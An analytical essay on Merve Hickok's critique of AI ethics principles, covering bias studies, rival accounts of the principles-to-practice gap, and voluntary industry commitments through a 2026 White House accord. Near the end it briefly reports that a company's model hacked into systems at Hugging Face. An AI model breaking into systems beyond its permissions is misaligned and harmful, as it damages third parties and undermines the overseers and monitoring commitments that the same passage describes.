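# Merve Hickok's "Lessons Learned from AI Ethics Principles for Future Actions"

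## The wave of AI ethics principles and Hickok's paper

AI ethics principles are published statements of the values, such as fairness or transparency, that AI development and use should respect. Governments, universities, campaign groups and companies such as Google wrote many of them in the late 2010s. Merve Hickok (2020), in *Lessons learned from AI ethics principles for future actions*, put the total at more than 100. She argued that the documents were too abstract to use, that they came mostly from the United States and Europe, and that they served the companies that had paid for some of them. She wanted accountability mechanisms outside the companies, which would make an organisation explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

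Her figure is modest. According to the news site Tech Monitor, a team at Arizona State University counted 634 programmes of non-binding AI rules of every kind published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 or later.

### What the principles look like

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) is a typical example. Its eight headings are wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Each principle is defined in a sentence or two, followed by some commentary. Under contestability, for example, people should have a "timely process" for challenging an AI system that significantly affects them. The document does not define "timely", and the commentary leaves the threshold for a significant effect to the context. The principles were voluntary,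 and in October 2025 the government replaced them with simpler guidance for industry that recommends six practices.

Among intergovernmental bodies the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, moved first. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) grew out of four meetings of an expert group of more than 50 people from governments, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. It contains five principles:

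- inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD text also contains five recommendations to governments on subjects such as research funding and job losses. A month after the OECD adopted the text, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

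Civil society groups tended to write more sharply. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists 12 rights, obligations and prohibitions. The guidelines give everyone the right to a final decision made by a person. They prohibit institutions from keeping secret profiling systems and national governments from giving their citizens general-purpose scores. They also require an institution to shut down a system that it can no longer keep under human control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, set up the Public Voice coalition in 1996 to give the public a say in decisions about the internet (Think Digital Partners, 2018). The guidelines had no legal force of their own, so the coalition asked governments to write them into national law.

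Even the blunter documents are general by design. Hickok gives the usual reason, which is that the right way to apply a value depends on the case, the time and the setting, and one text has to serve many fields. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last as the technology changed. The five principles in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* had to cover both combat and office work, and it is hard to see how a detailed rule could do that. The drawback is that two organisations can commit to "fairness" and mean different things by it.

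### Soft law, hard law and the second wave

Lawyers call all these documents soft law, meaning norms without legal penalties. Soft law also includes guidelines, technical standards and companies' voluntary commitments. Hard law consists of rules that a court or regulator can enforce. For AI, the OECD Council chose to adopt a Recommendation, which is not legally binding but carries an expectation that the countries adhering to it will do their best to follow it. The Council can also adopt a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain.

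Soft law appealed in large part because it was quick to develop. Regulation requires lengthy procedures, and according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, governments could not respond fast enough to the problems AI was creating. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant expected "sporadic piecemeal" regulation at best over the following few years and thought soft law would fill most of the gap. He was right at least about the volume of soft law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) still describes soft law on AI as more plentiful than hard law and quicker to develop, though it criticizes the many efforts for overlapping and competing with one another.

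Soft law can also turn into hard law. The European Union's binding AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an "AI system", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), likens soft law to a laboratory in which governments can try out an idea, such as algorithmic auditing, before they legislate. It also acknowledges a weakness, which is that compliance is usually voluntary and depends on an organisation's reputation, public scrutiny or internal controls. Each of these can work, but none of them gives redress, such as correction, reversal or compensation, to a person whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down for a loan.

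A second wave of documents followed the principles: checklists, toolkits and frameworks that were supposed to tell engineers and managers how to put them into practice. By 2019 there were enough of them for Jessica Morley, Luciano Floridi and two colleagues to write an overview, which Hickok cites. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) describe a similar shift among defence organisations from the "what" to the "how" of AI ethics. They think somebody has to work out what a principle requires of the system in question before anyone can write instructions for applying it, and that the defence documents mostly skipped this step.

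Moving from one wave to the next can take a long time, as it has in Australia. Researchers interviewed scientists and engineers at CSIRO, the national science agency, to see how their working habits matched the government's eight principles. The resulting study, *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), describes a remaining gap between high-level principles and techniques that developers could readily adopt. The later *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* is meant to close some of that gap for public agencies through five mechanisms for applying the same eight principles: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. Procurement is perhaps the most concrete of the five, since an agency has much more leverage over a supplier before it signs a contract than afterwards.

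The wider problem is called the principles-to-practice gap, the difference between an organisation's stated principles and what it does. A toolkit can narrow the gap when people want to act well but do not know how. It is less obviously useful when they know how and have reasons not to, and this limitation is the starting point for Hickok's impatience with the second wave.

### Two studies behind the urgency

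Hickok wrote that action was urgent because researchers and journalists had produced evidence of biased algorithms. She cited ten references for this, two of which became landmarks, but did not describe any of them.

One is *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica into Northpointe's COMPAS software, which predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS turned 137 items, some answered by the defendant and some taken from criminal records, into scores from 1 to 10. Race was not among the items. Judges saw the scores and sometimes acted on them. In Wisconsin, a judge looked at Paul Zilly's scores, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

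To test the software, the reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method, which treats any score above "low" as a prediction of higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

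Northpointe rejected the analysis, and ProPublica's own tables contain a figure more favourable to the company. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants went on to reoffend, so a high score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Whether the tool was fair therefore depends partly on which of these numbers should be equal. A principle that AI should be fair does not answer that question, and anyone who has to buy or regulate such a tool needs an answer. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to propel the study of algorithmic fairness.

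The other landmark study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a system could score well on either while failing on darker faces. They therefore assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist settle the skin-type labels.

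The systems' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the results differed widely by sex and skin type. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% for Microsoft to 34.7% for IBM, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs from some countries might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent image quality and a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. The study tested how well the systems classified faces by gender. It did not test whether they could identify a particular person, which is the use that leads to arrests.

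Both studies still give good reason for alarm, but they are less direct evidence of whether principles work. The COMPAS scores dated from 2013 and 2014, and Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in April and May 2017. The Australian Government, the OECD and The Public Voice had not yet published the documents described above, so those principles could hardly have prevented the harms. ProPublica's investigation is an example of the outside scrutiny that Hickok later asked for, because the reporters got the scores from the county sheriff through a public records request, not from Northpointe. Gender Shades is a less clear example. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, but Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sold one of the three systems they tested.

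### Hickok and her paper

Hickok came to AI ethics from human resources. She held senior roles in very large companies for more than 15 years, according to the University of Michigan School of Information, where she now lectures. At Bank of America Merrill Lynch, she was responsible for international recruitment technologies. Hickok (2023), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a US House subcommittee that she had left because hiring software, though it could open up opportunities, could also reject candidates for reasons unrelated to the job or their abilities. As she looked further, she found the same problem in lending, housing, education and health care.

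Hickok founded AIethicist.org, the only affiliation she gives in the paper. The site keeps an inventory of published AI principles, which she was already collecting before she criticised them in the paper. She is also president and research director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research organisation that trains people in AI policy, reviews national AI policies and advises bodies including the OECD and UNESCO. Her career suggests that she sees value in principles. In her 2023 testimony she called the OECD's "a remarkable achievement", then complained that the United States had been slow to put safeguards in place.

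The paper runs seven pages in the first volume of *AI and Ethics*, which labels it an opinion paper. The editors received it on 29 August 2020, accepted it on 2 September and put it online on 6 October. The four days between submission and acceptance probably left little time for outside review. Hickok declared no funding and no conflict of interest; a biography from the Center for AI and Digital Policy lists her as a member of the journal's founding editorial board.

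The paper contains no new data. Hickok takes her numbers from other people's work, chiefly surveys of published principles by Anna Jobin and colleagues and by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, and much of her criticism from scholars she cites. She did not measure whether any organisation behaved differently after publishing its principles, so the paper does not establish how wide the gap between principles and practice was in 2020.

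Hickok asks whose values the existing principles represent, looking at region, funders and the people who took part in drafting them. She also asks what needs to change, and how.

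## What Hickok argued and recommended

Hickok criticises AI ethics principles for being too abstract, mainly reflecting the values of the experts chosen to write them, and serving the companies that funded some of the work. These criticisms are connected because a narrow group writes the principles, the companies in that group have a reason to prefer promises to laws, and vague wording lets an organisation pick the meaning that suits it.

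### The same words with different meanings

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents and found five themes in more than half of them: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No theme appeared in all 84. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, whose survey Hickok also used, found fairness and non-discrimination in every document in a different sample of 36.

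The documents agree less than these counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues found that, for transparency, some documents recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended that they disclose how they used data, what a system could not do, or how much they had invested in AI. Few documents defined responsibility, and they disagreed about whether it lay with developers, designers, institutions or the industry. Data protection offices and non-profits made most of the calls for audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness or bias. Of the three terms, discrimination is the one that many countries define in law.

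Hickok concluded that differing definitions make it harder to hold anyone to a commitment. They also allow what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "digital ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks and combines principles to justify what it already does. This is a form of ethics washing, which means talking about ethics to look responsible or fend off regulation without changing conduct. The surveys are good evidence that definitions differ, but not that organisations choose them to justify existing practices, and Hickok gives no example of a company that did so.

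### Who wrote the documents

Hickok attributes 25% of the 84 documents to the United States, 15.5% to the United Kingdom, and 26% to the European Union, Canada, Iceland and Norway, or about 67% in all. The preprint of the survey by Jobin and colleagues gives slightly different shares for the United States and the United Kingdom, but the total is 56 documents either way. This figure may understate the imbalance, since most of the other 28 documents came from international bodies or had no country attached. Only nine came from a single country outside Hickok's Western group: four from Japan and one each from Australia, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No country in Africa, Latin America or Central Asia had issued one on its own.

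The surveys may have missed documents in languages they did not cover. Jobin and colleagues included documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and warned that their collection might lean towards English. Fjeld's team read documents in English, Chinese, French, German and Spanish. Hickok acknowledged the problem and replied that if other regions' work is overlooked because of language, the field has a barrier to remove. That is a reasonable view of what the field should do, but it does not establish how much the surveys missed.

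Language could easily explain why documents in Portuguese, Arabic or Russian were missing, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of documents from Kenya, Nigeria or Ghana, because both teams read English. The search method may also have contributed. Jobin and colleagues started from four web pages of links, kept by two academics in Britain and by the American Future of Life Institute, and then searched Google with English keywords, so a document unknown in those circles would have been hard to find in any language.

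Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022) found much the same gaps in a later and larger survey, *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*. They analysed 463 documents from a Council of Europe collection that covered 15 languages and ran to mid-2021. Three of the documents came from African states (Egypt, Kenya and Tunisia), seven from Latin America and none from Central Asia, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany together accounted for 149.

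Roche and colleagues also searched the texts for 11 groups of terms, including "Global South", "developing countries", "Africa" and "sustainable". A third of the documents contained none of them. The test was generous, since a document could pass by mentioning sustainability once, and crude, since a text can mention Africa without any African having had a say in it. A European institution had assembled the collection, so it may have some of the same biases as the earlier surveys. Still, only ten documents came from Africa and Latin America, even though the collection covered more languages and was more than five times as large. Language selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

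Hickok's figure for women is less reliable. She wrote that women made up only 31% of authors across 21 major guidelines, citing *The Ethics of AI Ethics* by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff. The preprint (Hagendorff, 2019) does cover 21 guidelines, but it gives the share of women as 37.1%. The share falls to 31.3% only without the three reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation led by women. Hickok's references list the published version (Hagendorff, 2020), which covers 22 guidelines and gives the share as 41.7%, or 31.3% without the four AI Now reports in that sample.

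The 31.3% figure, which excludes AI Now, also covers only 96 people across seven documents, 30 of them women. Half of the 22 guidelines did not give usable lists of authors. Men did outnumber women, but by much less than Hickok's readers would think. Her other gender figures describe the AI profession in general, not the people who wrote the principles. For example, men made up about 80% of AI professors at seven leading universities and 88% of contributors to three big machine learning conferences in 2017.

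### Do companies dominate?

In her abstract, Hickok writes that private companies from the "US-West axis dominate the conversation". She gives the share of documents produced by companies in four collections: 22% of the 36 in Fjeld's survey, 23% of Jobin's 84, 26% of 160 in an inventory kept by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, and 34% of 103 listed by the consultancy AI Ethics Lab. None of these is close to a majority. In the body of the paper, she makes the milder claim that companies produced almost as many documents as government agencies did.

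Jobin and colleagues counted 23 documents from companies and industry alliances and 26 from governments and intergovernmental bodies. They similarly took the near-equal shares as a sign that AI ethics concerned both the private and public sectors. In the later collection that Roche and colleagues used, the private sector issued only 59 of 463 documents (13%), though that collection includes many policy papers and reports of a kind that companies seldom write.

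Counting documents is a weak test of influence. A page of principles from Google probably reached more engineers than a longer report from a national ministry. Hickok described her breakdown as one of the "entities that funded" the principles, but Jobin and colleagues recorded who issued each document, not who paid for it. If a company had paid for a university's guidelines, the survey would have counted them as academic. Hickok worried that corporate partners finance much of university AI research, so companies may have had more influence than their share of documents suggests. She did not measure that influence, though, so "dominate" is too strong for the evidence she presents, and it would have been safer to write that Western institutions dominate.

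Hickok made a stronger case about companies' motives. She argued that companies that publish principles are also lobbying for self-governance and hoping to avoid stricter rules. She follows Hagendorff almost word for word in saying that companies continually discourage efforts to create binding law when they write their own guidelines and adopt "self-commitments". This is a plausible explanation of why a company would publish principles, but Hickok left some room for doubt. Some technology executives had called for regulation, and she wrote that it would take time and evidence to tell whether they meant it. Neither she nor Hagendorff names a bill that failed or was weakened because companies had published principles.

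### How to build, but seldom whether

Hickok also argued that AI ethics principles discuss how to design a system well but rarely address whether anyone should build it, or whether the developer's revenue model pushes bad products onto the market. For this she relied on Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark, who studied the assumptions behind statements of AI ethics. According to EngageMedia's *A critical view of AI ethics*, the three examined seven public statements and found that these presented ethical design as a job for experts and everyone else as mere stakeholders.

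Seven statements are weak evidence for a claim about more than 100, and there are exceptions. The 84 documents include the Public Voice's guidelines, which contain outright prohibitions. Jobin and colleagues also count the AI Now Institute's 2018 report as an ethics guideline, and Hickok quotes its criticism of the "trust us" style of corporate self-governance. Some of the documents therefore already contained her argument. "Rarely" still seems right for the short lists of values that companies published.

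She was harder on the checklists and toolkits that followed, and had four objections to them:

- They apply technical fixes to structural problems.
- They ignore the social, racial and economic context of those problems.
- They do not settle who is responsible and liable for the effects of AI.
- They draw attention away from business culture and exploitation.

Hagendorff found a related pattern in the 22 guidelines he compared. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them, and engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes for all three. Only two guidelines mentioned the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and the labour of the people who label data. This supports Hickok's first and fourth objections. The tools are still useful, because a company that wants to know whether its hiring software rejects more women than men needs a test for that, whatever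 its business model.

### Whether the principles failed

Hickok's call for urgent action relies on the tempting inference that, since a narrow group wrote the principles and biased systems went on harming people, the principles achieved nothing. She does not state the argument this bluntly.

The evidence does not support the conclusion. We can learn whose values a document contains from who wrote it, but not whether anybody followed it. If harm continues after a document appears, the document may have done nothing, or it may have prevented some other harm. To find out which, one would have to compare organisations before and after they adopted principles, or compare adopters with similar organisations that had none. Hagendorff asked whether guidelines influence decisions in AI and answered "No, most often not", but he approached the question "from a theoretical perspective".

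Hickok mistakenly wrote that 88% of the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed came out in 2018 and 2019, but they reported that 88% came out after 2016. Their list has ten documents from before 2017 and 24 from 2017, so 2018 and 2019 account for at most 50 of the 84, or 60%. The correct dates make the surge in publication look less sudden. About 40% of the documents had been public for more than two and a half years when she submitted her paper, so it was less premature to ask about their effects than her figure implies.

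When principles fall short, unequal authorship may not be the main reason. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt blamed the lack of professional duties and enforcement in AI development, a problem that a perfectly representative committee would also have faced. Hickok's case for inclusion does not depend on unequal authorship being the cause. She quotes another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, who argued that if we believe in democracy, listening to the people affected is "ethically and politically required". If he is right, the absence of whole continents from the drafting is a fault whether or not the documents changed anything. Hickok also feared that laws and standards based on the principles would repeat the same omissions, which is a reason to correct them early.

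### Wider participation and clearer definitions

Hickok wanted marginalised communities and people from the missing regions to help write future principles, standards and laws. She suggested using Design Justice, a method she took from the scholar and designer Sasha Costanza-Chock. It treats everyone as an expert on their own experience, and aims to share a design's benefits and burdens fairly and give people a meaningful part in decisions. Hickok warned that technical experts tend to take over even when the public takes part, so she argued that people should be heard whether or not they have formal scientific training.

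Hickok's model was a United Nations consultation on digital cooperation that invited responses from anyone interested, anywhere in the world. Research centres and campaign groups could use similar calls to find out who is already working on AI in a region, and then fund partnerships with them. She also proposed fellowships and policy teams that mix disciplines and include researchers from under-represented regions, and wanted governments, companies and universities to pay for such cooperation. These ideas are sensible and fairly cheap. Her version for companies is less convincing. A company would use the consultation to learn which AI products different communities adopt and what they value. This is hard to distinguish from market research, and the company would still make the decisions after hearing from the community.

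Hickok's second recommendation was to define principles more clearly. Hickok accepted that cultures will rank values differently, but thought everyone should understand a stated principle in the same way and know what it looks like in practice. This will be difficult to combine with the first recommendation, since each new group added to the discussion may bring another idea of fairness. Jobin and colleagues saw the same difficulty. They wanted countries to harmonise their approaches without erasing moral differences, and called for a process of deliberation to settle disagreements between regions. Hickok did not propose such a process, or explain how a document can be precise and still apply to every field.

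Hickok wanted clearer definitions because she thought principles were worth keeping. They condense complicated questions into a few values that many people can commit to, and they let citizens and consumers judge a company by the values it has announced, even if no court will enforce them. This is a good defence, but it depends on the wording. For example, Australia's principles call for a "timely process" without defining it, which is of little help to somebody who has waited six months to challenge a decision.

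Hickok's third recommendation was to scrutinise the companies that make AI systems as well as the systems themselves, including their business and labour practices, workplace culture, incentives and environmental effects. She also called for policies to challenge toxic workplaces and make hiring, pay and performance more transparent. One reason was that she expected a more diverse workforce to build less biased systems, though she offered no evidence for this.

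### Accountability outside the company

Hickok's strongest demand was for "genuine accountability mechanisms, external to companies and accessible to populations". Hickok argued that people must be able to contest any AI system that becomes part of their lives, get an explanation of it, and obtain redress. In the same passage, Hickok asked which systems deserve to be built, which problems most need attention, who is best placed to build the systems, and who decides.

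Much of the credit for this demand belongs to others. At the end of the passage, Hickok cites Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism and a December 2018 article by the legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, headlined "Not enough people are asking if artificial intelligence should be built in the first place". Hickok does not separate her own wording from theirs, so the demand is best treated as one she adopted from them. She added the comparison with surveys of who had written the principles, presenting the demand as the alternative to trusting those authors.

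Following the European Commission official Paul Nemitz, Hickok wrote that ethical rules can come before law and suggest what it should contain, but cannot replace it. She saw regulation as only one of several tools. The idea that ethical rules can inform law fits awkwardly with her charge that company principles discourage legislation. Both could be true if governments borrow from some documents while companies use others to argue that no law is necessary. Hickok did not distinguish between the two kinds, so a legislator who read the paper would not learn which documents to build on and which to distrust.

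Hickok also leaves most of the practical details unspecified. She does not name a regulator or say whether AI needs a new one. Nor does she say whether the developer of a system or the organisation using it should be liable for harm, what a victim would have to prove, or what penalty would follow. "External" could describe a court, an ombudsman, an auditor or a newspaper, which have very different powers, and an auditor whom the company pays and can dismiss is only weakly external. It is also unclear what "accessible" would require, for example whether people could complain without a lawyer or would have to be told that an algorithm was involved.

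Hickok's proposal leaves liability unresolved, which was one of her own objections to the technical tools. The paper is a seven-page opinion piece written to change the direction of a field rather than to draft a statute, so it could not resolve every such question. Her later work on procurement and legislation is more specific.

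## Whether voluntary promises change what companies do

Hickok wanted more people to help write the principles in clearer language, and wanted companies to be accountable to someone outside them. Other writers explain the gap between principles and practice differently, and some of their explanations imply that wider participation and clearer wording would achieve little.

### Rival explanations

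Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, because many statements of AI ethics closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. He argued that those principles work in medicine thanks to four things that AI development lacks:

- Common aims. Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's main duty is to its shareholders.
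- Professional norms. Medicine has built up its idea of a good doctor over centuries and revised it after failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
- Proven methods. Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases turn a medical principle into a rule for the ward.
- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. A computing society can expel a member, who can then go on working.

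Wider participation would supply none of the four, and Mittelstadt also doubted that clearer wording could settle much. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which people with different political beliefs sincerely understand differently, so people who all accept one definition probably still disagree about what it means. Hickok hoped for one shared meaning, but Mittelstadt expected that developers and others would have to work out what a principle means for each kind of system, and would keep disagreeing.

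Brent Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. This fits awkwardly with his proposal to pay less attention to individual professionals and more to the organisations that employ them, because a licence binds the engineer but not the employer's business model. His comparison with medicine also gives Hickok some support. The medical profession already had oaths and codes when American researchers ran the Tuskegee study, in which they left black men with syphilis untreated. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, so some of medicine's good conduct comes from law.

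Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, judge companies less harshly. They describe a firm as a group of coalitions with competing aims, in which real ethical concern exists alongside commercial calculation and public relations. They give five explanations for the gap between principles and practice, none of which requires bad faith: AI's effects are complicated, responsibility is spread over many people, engineers and social scientists frame problems differently, there are too many tools to choose from, and a company's own processes get in the way. For example, an engineer may feel responsible for a product's quality and a manager for its revenue, while the ethicist only gives advice, leaving nobody responsible for harm to society at large.

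Hickok suspected that companies have reasons not to act on their principles, whereas Schiff and colleagues think many people inside companies want to act on them but can't. Schiff and colleagues propose an impact assessment, in which a company examines a system's likely effects on well-being and involves the people affected, though Hickok would presumably have asked who checks the assessment.

Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), published in the same journal as Hickok's paper, took the bleakest view. It called the principles meaningless because their terms were contested, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignored ethics, and toothless because nobody faced consequences for breaking them. Hickok agreed with much of this but wanted to repair the principles, while Munn considered them a dangerous distraction and preferred work on systems of oppression or, more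 narrowly, on accuracy and auditing.

Björn Lundgren replied, in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, that principles have legitimate uses that Munn overlooked. Elizabeth Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, conceded that principles are a poor starting point for writing detailed rules, but thought their main value was their influence on the culture of AI development. Her view is plausible but hard to test, because culture changes slowly and for many reasons.

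### Codes of ethics and the staff who apply them

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code had no observable effect. Hickok does not cite the experiment, although Hagendorff's paper, on which she relied heavily, describes it.

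The experiment is weak evidence of what a code does over several years in a company, because participants answered hypothetical questions without a deadline or a manager to worry about. The ACM code also covers computing in general, not AI in particular, and a sample of 168 people may not be large enough to detect a small effect.

Mittelstadt cites broader evidence from a meta-analysis of studies of professional behaviour. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This suggests that publishing values on a company website does little by itself. It also gives some support to Hickok's emphasis on accountability, though an employer can enforce a code without any of the outside scrutiny she wanted.

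The people who would do this work inside AI companies are often in a weak position. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees had little authority over products and depended on informal relationships with product teams. They made progress when they could present a change as preparation for regulation or as quality control, but these arguments did not work for many other ethical concerns.

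The interviewees were describing their own jobs, so they may have overstated the resistance they met. Still, the interviews support Schiff and colleagues' view that staff are willing but their organisations don't help them. The interviews also suggest that voluntary ethics work makes more progress when a law seems to be coming, so it is risky for a government to treat such work as a reason not to legislate.

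### The 2023 White House commitments

A voluntary commitment is a specific public promise, so it should be easier to check than a principle. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to:

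- test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a trained model
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
- report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their safety
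- give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
- develop AI to help with society's greatest challenges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got the point if its documents showed it had done what it promised.

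The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The published paper is inconsistent about both averages. Its results section gives 53.3% overall, which is a trivial difference, and 22.9% for model weights, but the company scores described in the paper fit 17%.

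Some individual indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. None of the 16 satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

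A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to reveal exactly how it guards its model weights. The scoring could also be generous. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they could get full marks for watermarking by default. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

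The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, and Wang and colleagues say the commitments' ambiguous wording was a main cause. Hickok had criticized AI ethics principles for the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, fit the company's business, and require regular public reports.

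Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have scored well because they promised things they were already doing.

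Hickok had assessed the same commitments in July 2024. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and Hickok reviewed the replies, which came from all but Inflection. She saw some good practices in how the companies handled their own products, but thought the companies fell far short on governance and the protection of rights. She also objected that many were still making unsubstantiated claims about what their products could do.

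Hickok based her judgement on the companies' brief replies, so it is weaker evidence than the later scores from Wang and colleagues, which measured whether companies had kept their promises. But she was asking the harder question of whether people were any better protected. A company could score 100% and still offer nothing to someone its software had wrongly rejected for a job.

### Google's weapons pledge

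Companies can also withdraw their promises. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles. Some were very general, such as "Be socially beneficial", which Schiff and colleagues cite as leaving open how a company will carry it out. But Google also listed applications that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Hickok thought such statements about what a company should not build were rare.

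Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google did not need anyone's consent to drop the pledge and faced no legal penalty for doing so.

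The pledge may have kept Google out of some military work during the more than six years it stood, since a company has little reason to delete a promise that doesn't restrict it. Because the pledge was specific, the public could also see exactly what Google had withdrawn, which is one of the uses Hickok saw for principles. But it lasted only as long as Google wanted it to. Mittelstadt had found "some cause for hope" in the employees' protests, but warned that reputational risk matters only as long as the public remembers the issue.

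### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not.

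Duball (2026) summarises the text's four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) and give the staff who oversee this enough power to do it. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on the controls. One aim is to stop models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's had done at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

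The 2023 commitments already provided for testing by outsiders. The Accord adds an auditor and a role for the board, which strengthens the accountability Hickok wanted. But none of the points Duball describes deals with discrimination or privacy, which worried Hickok and which the 2023 commitments at least mentioned.

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report:

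- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce technical controls.
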